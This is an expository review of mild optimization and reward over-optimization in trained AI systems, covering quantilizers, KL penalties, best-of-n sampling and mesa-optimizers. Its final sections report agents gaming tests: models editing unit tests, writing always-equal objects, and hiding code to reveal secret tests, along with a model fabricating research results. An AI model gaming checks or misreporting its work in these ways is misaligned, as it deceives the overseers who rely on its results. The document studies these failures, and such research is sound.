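In the designs discussed so far, the designers know where the planning steps are, but in a trained neural network nobody wrote them. The 2023 team pointed out that the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, is itself a kind of soft optimizer. It adjusts the network's weights in small, noisy steps, and if the step size stays constant, it hovers around the best weights without settling on them. With very many weights, it rarely gets close. But this only makes the choice of weights mild, and a network with slightly worse weights can still contain a powerful search.

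Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the standard account of how this could happen. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and they call it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs a search of this kind, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", which is an inner optimizer in the sense used here.

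They compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes but produced human brains that pursue their own goals, so some people decide not to have children. They also describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things. Both goals score perfectly in training and lead to different behavior only when the doors are blue.

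Hubinger and colleagues warned that training might produce a powerful search that nobody intended, and that the search might pursue the wrong objective. Unintended search alone is enough to defeat a mild design. Designers might train a network on a score that stops rising once the car is pink, but after training, the network's actions depend on the inner search's objective instead, and nothing guarantees that this objective has a ceiling.

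This is why Yudkowsky wanted the optimizing power of such processes to count against the agent. The definition from Hubinger and colleagues clarifies what to count but also shows why counting is difficult. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so observers can't tell by watching its behavior. The definition also doesn't measure how much a system optimizes, which a mildness limit requires. An inner search that returns the best of a million drafts contributes about 20 bits of optimization, while a 10% limit on the visible choice allows only 3.3. Gillen worried that a network trained to optimize mildly might learn to appear milder than it was.

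Hubinger and colleagues were confident in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous inner optimizers. They described the conditions that lead training to produce such optimizers as very poorly understood.

### Looking for search inside trained networks

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, have since found planning that no one programmed. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The network was trained model-free, meaning that it learned from rewards without a built-in planner or model of the game.

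The network stores its intended moves in certain groups of internal values, which the researchers call path channels. A high value at one square means, for example, that the network intends to push a box there to the right. The network builds routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This suppression is a maximizing step of the kind in the pink-car table, and the network learned it in training.

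The researchers tested whether these channels carry the plan. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the network take a different action in about 88% of cases. The researchers analyzed one trained network in detail and found the same patterns in four others.

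This network is less clearly an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. It extends and prunes routes, but the description doesn't include a stage that ranks finished plans by an explicit score. An auditor applying Yudkowsky's rule would still want to count it, since it compares alternatives and discards the weaker ones.

In one experiment, researchers adjusted something close to a mildness parameter inside a network. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and they got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. This suggests that people who understand a planning mechanism can adjust it directly. But the researchers strengthened the mechanism rather than weakening it, and those weights control how long a route the network can sustain, not how hard it searches for the best one. Even in this small network, they could not label 21 of the 96 channels.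 Auditors of a large language model would have to find its search processes among far more components, then estimate how many options each considers.

Behavior alone is a weaker guide to whether an agent plans. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents that learned to forage in an open-ended simulated world, also without a built-in world model. They returned to places they had visited, explored where they were uncertain and kept track of locations in a map-like way. Researchers usually associate such behavior with explicit planning, but it could also come from good habits and memory.

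### Strong answers without an agent

Finding no inner optimizer in a network would not show that its answers are mild. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes a fictional text-prediction model with no goals, no memory between answers and about ten seconds of thought per answer. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short script that would query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

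The user doesn't run the script, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened if he had. The code might have crashed or placed a lot of unwanted orders. Or one of the copies might have detected that the others were badly coordinated and written code to fix this, and later copies might have added a shared database, spread to other computers and shut down less efficient branches. Nobody trained the model to build an agent, and it had no goal of building one. It produced the script because training had made it good at answering questions, and the script was a very good answer. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from strong optimization, and that agents are the most accessible tool for it.

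The story's later stages need many things to go right, and Veedrac admits that the code might just break. One critic in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objected that the essay treats agency and optimization power as independent, which the critic called clearly false under any reasonable definition. The objection has some merit, since the script is itself a simple agent with a goal. But the essay's practical point still holds, because the system that produced the script was not an agent.

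Limits on a model's goals, memory or thinking time would not have stopped this script, which is only a few lines long. A limit on how far an answer may depart from ordinary ones would probably have done better, since few people asked about paperclips would reply with a program that consults them repeatedly and runs whatever they suggest. But the user's request for a better way pushes toward rarer answers, and if each new request applies a fresh 10% limit to the previous answers, the limits multiply as they do within a plan. The remaining safeguard in the story is that a person reads the script before running it, and a system that runs its own code automatically lacks this check.

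## Limiting optimization when training on a learned reward

Companies that train language models already use something close to a mildness limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy objective. The base distribution is the language model before this last stage, when it imitates human writing and usually also some demonstrations of good answers. Developers can limit optimization during training, by penalizing distance from the base model, or afterwards, by drawing a fixed number of answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

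According to Kwa and colleagues, the penalty is usually used to prevent unstable behavior and overfitting to the reward model. MIRI's arguments weren't the reason these limits were adopted, but the limits have the effect Taylor wanted from a quantilizer. Unlike most proposals for mild agents, they have also been measured in a body of experiments.

### A price on leaving the base model

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward model's score for it. The developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

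$$E_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

with the divergence in nats. This is the formula Ortega and Braun used for costly decisions, and its solution is the reweighting rule from the video game table:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Writing out the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_\beta$ shows that the objective equals $\left(\log Z - D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)\right)/\beta$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to make it zero by setting $\pi$ equal to $\pi_\beta$.

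At β = 1, if one answer scores 2 points higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 7.4. An answer the base model would never give keeps a probability of zero, as with a quantilizer. But there is no limit on how much more likely a possible answer can become if its reward is high enough.

Nobody can calculate $Z$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead approximate the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the model in small steps. They often change the penalty's weight during training to keep the divergence near a target, so the penalty acts as a rough limit on the divergence.

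The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers the new model gives. If a model diverges from its base by 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer diverges by 10 nats, and an agent that writes 100,000 tokens in one session diverges by 2,000, so a limit that looks tight per token may hardly restrict the model on a long task.

### Drawing n answers and keeping the best

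Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged and makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, because an answer can be chosen only if it appears among the $n$ draws. A quantilizer with $q = 1/n$ has the same limit.

The two methods differ slightly in which answers they choose. A 1% quantilizer always picks from the top 1%, whereas the winner of 100 draws comes from the top 1% only about 63% of the time. In the video game with the glitch, both would use the glitch in about 1% of games. The divergence of best-of-n is

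$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 3.6 nats at $n = 100$, compared with 4.6 for the quantilizer.

Each additional nat of divergence from the base model multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per answer, and reaching 20 would take more than a billion, so the compute required keeps best-of-n fairly mild even if no one intends it to. Training has no such limit, because once the developers have changed the model's weights, an answer 20 nats from the base takes no more compute to produce than any other.

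### The over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before the results get worse. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

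The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ for constants that depend on the reward model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score, relative to the starting model | $d(a - b\,d)$ | $d(a - b\log d)$ |
| Peak | $d = a/2b$ | $\log d = a/b - 1$ |
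| Divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the divergence at the peak | about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak |

The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Independent, normally distributed errors would not make the gold score fall, so Gao and his co-authors attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimization.

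In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain, and also the same harm, so a mildness parameter set as a budget in nats for one method gives little guidance for another. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure of the amount of optimization when the methods differ. Some changes to a model add divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal.

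In their experiments, a stronger KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping the training sooner. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, and they switched it off in all their other runs. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far the model could move in each update, which slowed the total movement even without a penalty.

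Two language models of different sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same divergence. The larger one had less to gain but did not over-optimize more. This would be reassuring if it held for much larger models, but two sizes are too few to show that it does, and none of these models was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and his co-authors expected that their curves might no longer fit once models can do so.

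They also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh human comparisons during training. If developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ stages and train a new reward model at each, the final gold score should rise by $b\,d\log k$. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage.

### How later work changed the picture

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and train the language model on people's comparisons in one step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a curve quadratic in the divergence, but a curve quadratic in $d$, like the best-of-n formula, fitted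 about as well. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula.

The same experiments showed a drawback of tight limits. Models with a small KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as an answer's length, as did small models. A limit on divergence restricts how much a model changes but not in what way, so a model with a small budget may use all of it on whichever feature raises the reward most easily.

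In 2022, Gao and his co-authors could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They assume that possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction $p$ of them suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the average gain over the base model is at most

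$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The two terms come from separate limits. With normally distributed rewards, no policy within $K$ nats of a base policy that is independent of the rewards can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At 3.6 nats that limit is 2.7σ, while best-of-100 selection using the true rewards would gain 2.5σ. The other limit comes from the data. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Because the comparisons give no information about other answers, no training method can do better than the best of those $2pM$.

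The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If $p$ is 1% and developers have 300,000 comparisons, the useful budget is about 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats to the budget and raise the ceiling on the gain by about 12%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, the proposed rule (growth with the square root of log $M$) explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57.1%. Growth with log $M$ explained practically as much, 99.0%, and did slightly better than the proposed rule when they added noise to that proxy's labels. The results for the larger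 proxies supported the proposed rule more clearly.

The experiments confirm that the peak moves slowly with data, but a developer can't use them to locate the peak, because the researchers found each one using the gold score. Their theorem also doesn't predict the harm from going too far. Its best proxy is a correct Bayes estimate, so divergence beyond the useful budget neither helps nor hurts. The decline that Gao et al. saw must come from errors that a real reward model makes and a perfect estimate wouldn't. The experiments also used no reinforcement learning or human judges.

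Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also reason from how much the designers have told the system, but they consider far more capable agents. They count the bits of information that a proxy holds about what its designers want, and prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent that maximizes a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information. The labels on 300,000 comparisons hold at most 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes.

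They define a catastrophe as a result well below what an agent that knows nothing would achieve. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. They also establish that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. This is the strongest claim in this literature in favor of stopping partway, but in their setup the danger comes from competence itself, so the limit works by making the agent less competent.

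### Stopping early

Taylor and colleagues described early stopping as an ad hoc form of mild optimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rule for when to stop, with a guarantee.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. A policy's score is how far it lies in that direction. Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which still raises the proxy but more slowly. If the face turns the path far enough, the true reward starts to fall.

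Suppose the designers are confident that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. Any step that makes an angle of less than 90° − θ with the proxy must then raise the true reward too, whichever reward in that range is the true one. The proxy rises more slowly as the step's angle to it grows, so the rule is to stop training as soon as the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible rate. Training therefore stops sooner when the designers trust the proxy less. If θ is 10 degrees, it continues until the rate has fallen to 17% of the maximum, but at 30 degrees it stops at 50%, and at 60 degrees at 87%.

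Karwowski and colleagues tried this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random worlds of up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops before any reward within the angle could fall, and most of those are not the true one. In the four-fifths of experiments where the true reward would never have fallen, stopping early could only reduce it.

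If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments. This is plausible for a narrow task, but experts can judge only situations that someone has thought to show them. Maier and colleagues would object that nobody can bound the error in advance for a general-purpose system. The calculation also needs the frequencies of all actions in all situations, which developers can only approximate for a large model.

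In RLHF, developers mostly rely on evaluations separate from the reward. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the typical failure as a run that looks healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while separate evaluations peak and then decline. The model may have learned to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or to repeat rare tokens that trigger a quirk in the reward model. Separate evaluations detect this as long as training doesn't target them too. If developers use the same evaluation to choose among hundreds of runs, it becomes another proxy being optimized.

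### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Using KL divergence alone to decide when to stop training is less safe than it looks, because a KL limit restricts only an average. Kwa and colleagues proved their heavy-tail theorem by constructing a policy that makes very highly rewarded answers slightly more likely and leaves the probabilities of other answers almost unchanged.

Suppose the chance that a random answer from the base model has a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. The policy raises this chance to $10/t$ but keeps the relative probabilities the same among the answers above $t$ and among the rest.

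| Reward threshold $t$ | Base chance of exceeding it | New chance | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 nats |

In the second row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are the same as before, and the divergence is about a ten-thousandth of that from best-of-100. Yet the average reward has risen as much as in the first row. Raising the factor of 10 and the threshold together lets the policy gain any amount of reward with arbitrarily little divergence, so no KL limit above zero prevents this. The method fails with a light tail, because extreme rewards are so rare that making them common enough to raise the average takes too much divergence.

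Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for text that a 7-billion-parameter reward model, one of those whose tails looked light, would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the base model was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1% of answers would add only about 0.02 to the average reward while producing a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model. That is a small gain for such a large divergence, though a stronger search might find text with a better ratio.

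Gold scores fell in the models that Gao and his co-authors studied, even though the reward errors had light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors were not independent of quality, since answers that exploit the reward model's errors tend to be bad. OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones. Developers can prevent the extreme version of this failure by capping the reward, but a cap suits some tasks better than others. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, has no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing.

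### Ordinary actions that lead somewhere unusual

A KL penalty usually compares the probabilities that two policies assign to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues showed in an insulin simulation that such a penalty can miss small departures that accumulate, so they prefer to penalize differences in how often the two policies visit each situation.

Their argument starts by defining a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy normally visits. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in their usual way. The correlation can fail where the base policy rarely goes. They prove that maximizing the proxy minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

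They also recommend replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. Both start from the factor by which the new policy makes something more likely. KL averages the logarithm of that factor, so a ten-million-fold increase counts as 16 nats. Chi-squared averages the factor itself (minus 1), so the same increase counts as ten million. The quantilizer's bound is stricter still because it limits the largest factor. In the second row of the table of rare answers, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so a chi-squared limit would rule out that policy.

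Kwa and colleagues point out that their heavy-tail result also applies to a KL penalty on situations. Penalizing situations instead of actions fixes the insulin problem, but fixing the problem of rare, enormous rewards takes a different kind of divergence. Penalizing situations also worked better than penalizing actions in Laidlaw and colleagues' other two settings, pandemic policy and RLHF, and chi-squared was generally less sensitive than KL to the weight on the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate the divergence with a second network trained to tell the two policies apart, so the limit depends on how accurate that network is.

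The two comparisons mostly agree for a chatbot that writes one answer, because the tokens determine the text, but for an agent that acts in the world, they can differ as much as they did for the patient.

### Imitators that can't rule anything out

These limits all measure distance from a base model, which only imitates the people its designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL limit can fail for this reason even if those people would never do anything harmful.

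Part of the problem is that an agent can have no divergence from an imitator and still diverge greatly from the person imitated. Suppose a careful engineer would never delete the backups, but an imitator trained on a finite sample of her work assigns that action a probability of one in a million. The imitator is very close to the engineer, and an agent that copies it exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent's divergence from the engineer is infinite, because it might delete the backups and she never would.

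The larger problem is how a good imitator handles new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person it imitates and gives shorter ones more weight. One hypothesis might be "she is a careful engineer". Another might be "she is a careful engineer until the first day of 2031, and then does whatever maximizes this reward". All observations from before 2031 fit both equally well, so no amount of that data can lower the weight of the second hypothesis relative to the first. The second is longer only by a short description of the date and the reward.

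Suppose the extra description takes 50 bits. On the first day of 2031, the imitator must still give the reward-maximizing behavior a probability of roughly one in 2⁵⁰, so an agent can adopt that behavior permanently while adding about 50 bits (35 nats) of divergence. That is far less than the 2,000 nats that one long session might use at 0.02 nats per token.

A smaller limit on divergence from the imitator helps less than one might expect. An agent with the same divergence as best-of-100, about 5.2 bits, could follow the reward-maximizing plan about 11% of the time. Best-of-100, which chooses among whole plans drawn from the imitator, would follow it less than once in a trillion tries.

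More training data improves the imitator in familiar situations, but the agent needs only one simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

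Real language models are not ideal imitators, and no current agent waits for a particular date to seize control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues did fine-tune a real model, Mixtral, with a KL penalty, and found that it exploited the base model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behavior. They described the result as bad but not catastrophic. The theorem is alarming because of the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple, which they say the experiment doesn't test.

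Changing the measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. Total variation distance, another common measure, is worse, because a limit of 1% lets the agent shift 1% of its probability to any plan, even one the base model would never produce. One proposed remedy is an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain instead of spreading its guesses, which would leave the agent little unfounded probability to exploit. The ideal version takes too much computation to run, so nobody has been able to test it.

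### What reasoning models have kept

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models were reinforcement learning agents with a KL penalty toward a base model. That is less clear for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which are trained largely on automatic checks, such as unit tests and known answers to math problems, and less on a learned reward. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1, has a KL term in its objective. DAPO, a 2025 method from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. The companies behind the strongest models of 2026 publish little about their training objectives, so outsiders can't tell how common either choice is. Aouad and colleagues still describe a fixed divergence budget as the consensus recipe, but they are writing about training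 on learned preferences.

Leaving out the penalty term may matter more than it seems. If the reward is 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing, the penalized solution multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so honest and dishonest ways of passing keep their original proportions. For example, if the base model passes honestly 10% of the time and by exploiting a flaw in the check 0.1% of the time, about 1% of the trained model's passes will be exploits, however large β is. Without the term, nothing in the objective preserves that ratio, and training can settle on whichever method it reinforces.

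The protection weakens on hard problems even with the term. If the base model solves a problem honestly once in a million attempts and exploits the check once in 10,000, about 99% of the passing answers will be exploits. The same ratio of disasters to successes limits any quantilizer.

Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization* proposes creating the same flatness on purpose when the reward is not simply pass or fail. It would smoothly cap the reward at a chosen threshold, then train with an ordinary KL-regularized algorithm. Answers well above the threshold would all get about the same reward, so the trained model would choose among them in roughly the base model's proportions, as a quantilizer does. In the video game, with a threshold of 3 points, the model would play skillfully in 99.9% of games and use the glitch in 0.1%, compared with 25.7% under the uncapped reward at β = 2.

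This method needs almost no new components, so it is one of the more practical ideas for giving a KL penalty a quantilizer's guarantee. Kolb intended to compare it with standard RLHF on small language models, using a larger reward model as the judge of true value. Someone still has to choose the threshold without seeing the true reward. With a threshold of 6 points instead of 3, the resulting policy would use the glitch in every game.

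## Whether trained agents stop at a good enough result

A KL penalty or early stopping limits how far training moves a model. It doesn't determine whether the trained agent will do an adequate job and then stop, and an agent can have either kind of mildness without the other.

Suppose a developer trains the painting robot only to copy one human painter and ends the training early, so there has been very little optimization. If the painter was a perfectionist who kept retouching until someone sent him home, the robot will also keep retouching, and nobody will be there to stop it.

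Extensive search can also produce a system that stops at a good enough result. If a computer tried ten billion thermostat designs and scored those that overshot lower, the winner would still switch the heating off at 20 degrees. Training the robot over millions of jobs with a reward that falls whenever it paints a second car would probably produce a robot that stops at one car. But with that much training, the robot would also learn to exploit any gap in the reward, such as a missing penalty for locking the owner out.

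Ordinary pass-or-fail training tends to produce agents that try too hard, even though the reward can't go above 1. Suppose a robot that sprays the car and leaves passes inspection 90% of the time, and one that checks its work three times passes 97% of the time. If the reward doesn't penalize time, training strengthens the habit of checking, and then any other habit that raises the pass rate. This can happen without the robot representing a score or calculating anything. A learned habit of persisting looks much like a goal of maximizing from the outside, so most of the evidence below is hard to interpret.

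Studies of over-optimization in training don't answer the question either. Quality need not fall with more optimization when the errors have light tails and are independent of the goal, so *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, overstates the case in calling the eventual fall "a structural guarantee" of optimizing a simplified objective. Even where quality does fall, the curves only compare the average quality of answers after different amounts of training. To find out whether an agent stops, researchers have to observe it in a situation where going too far would raise its score.

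### Games with planted bugs

Taylor and colleagues proposed buggy games in 2016 to test whether trained agents stop at a good enough result. Researchers running these games would have to measure the score as well as the use of glitches, because an agent that presses buttons at random would also almost never use a glitch.

Carey's Video Pinball experiment came close to this design, using a trick that was already in the game. Researchers may rarely need to plant bugs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which agents exploited errors in a physics simulator to "surf" on boxes, found blind spots in a learned model of the world, or took advantage of a game's scripted opponents. It also argues that the common sense of large pretrained models does not prevent such behavior and often gives the optimizer better tools for it. These anecdotes can't show how often this happens, because people record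 the strange runs but not the many ordinary ones.

### Coding tasks that only a cheat can pass

To measure how often agents exploit tests, researchers need tasks where they can recognize every exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from ordinary coding benchmarks. Each original task has a written specification and a set of unit tests, small programs that check the code's output. The researchers had a language model alter the tests to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer changes, so that a test requires 3, for example, where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers. The researchers instructed agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass counted as cheating.

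OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks made from SWE-bench, which involves repairs to real software projects, and on 2.9% of those made from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote an object that evaluates as equal to whatever a test compares it with, or a function that counts its calls and changes its output accordingly. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

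Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions. All the figures below are for conflicting tasks.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a human, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
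| Option to stop and call a human, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions allowed instead of one, SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the short puzzles, GPT-5 almost always complied. Much of its cheating on them probably came from misunderstanding what the user wanted, since a model determined to pass would have ignored the instruction. On SWE-bench, more than half of the cheating remained under the strictest prompt, so misunderstanding is a weaker explanation there.

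The last row suggests that frustration has a small effect on cheating. The cheating rate rose only to 38% with ten submissions, whereas an independent 33% chance of cheating on each submission would have brought it to 98%. Whether a model cheats therefore seems to depend mostly on the model and the task.

*ImpossibleBench* is a limited test of mildness because an honest agent fails every task. A satisficer whose threshold is "the tests pass" would therefore cheat as readily as a maximizer. The 2016 games would show whether an agent that could do well honestly uses the glitch to do better. The SWE-Bench Pro runs by Sun and colleagues are closer to this kind of test, because an honest repair was possible and GPT-5.6 Sol still read the official fix far more often at high effort than at low effort.

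### Keeping a quantity near its target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested more directly whether a model stops when it has enough. Its tests are based on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps things like its temperature within a range, since too much harms it as well as too little. In one test, a model had to keep two quantities near target values while random changes pushed them up and down. At each step it chose how much of each to consume, then saw the new levels and a reward that fell when either quantity was too high or too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each ran ten trials of 100 steps.

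Both models handled a single quantity well. With two, they often did well at first and then pushed one of them up without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini started increasing its consumption of the second quantity by 5 units at almost every step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. In another run, it behaved correctly for about 40 steps, then drifted and finished 227 above the target.

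A second test offered two goods with diminishing returns and a limit of 10 units per step, so the best policy was to keep them balanced. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a mixture, but from step 11 it took 10 units of the first good and none of the second, ending with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second. An explicit hint about balancing helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still fixated on one good in a run with the hint.

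Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these models to runaway optimizers. The comparison fits the quantities the models consumed, but the model in the first test wasn't pursuing its score too hard. Its reward was highest at the target, and it saw that reward at every step, so an agent that maximized its reward would have stopped consuming. The model lost track of a bounded goal, which is a serious fault in an agent that is supposed to stop.

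One of their explanations is that language models tend to continue patterns, including the pattern of their own recent outputs. This seems more likely to me than a hidden drive to maximize, if only because it also covers the runs in which nothing grew.

A sequence of consumption amounts such as 15, 20, 25 is easy to continue, and so is the same choice repeated 90 times. The models also settled into pointless patterns, such as harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, or for a while using only the amounts 0 and 7. *BioBlue* is meant to illustrate kinds of failure. It gives no total scores, and some runs succeeded to the end, so it doesn't show how common these failures are. Both models are small and date from 2024.

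### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, encountered the problem while estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. When METR ran the model on its software tasks in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

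The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR trusted none of these figures. Leaving the attempts out also removed all the data for several long tasks, because the model had cheated in every attempt at them.

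This is good evidence that a strong model will break the rules for a score, but cheating is different from excessive effort. An exploit sometimes takes less work than solving the problem. Wang and colleagues defined cheating as using such a loophole, and an agent that economized on effort might do so more often. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect the rate of cheating. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for the model, so the behavior wasn't confined to METR's setup.

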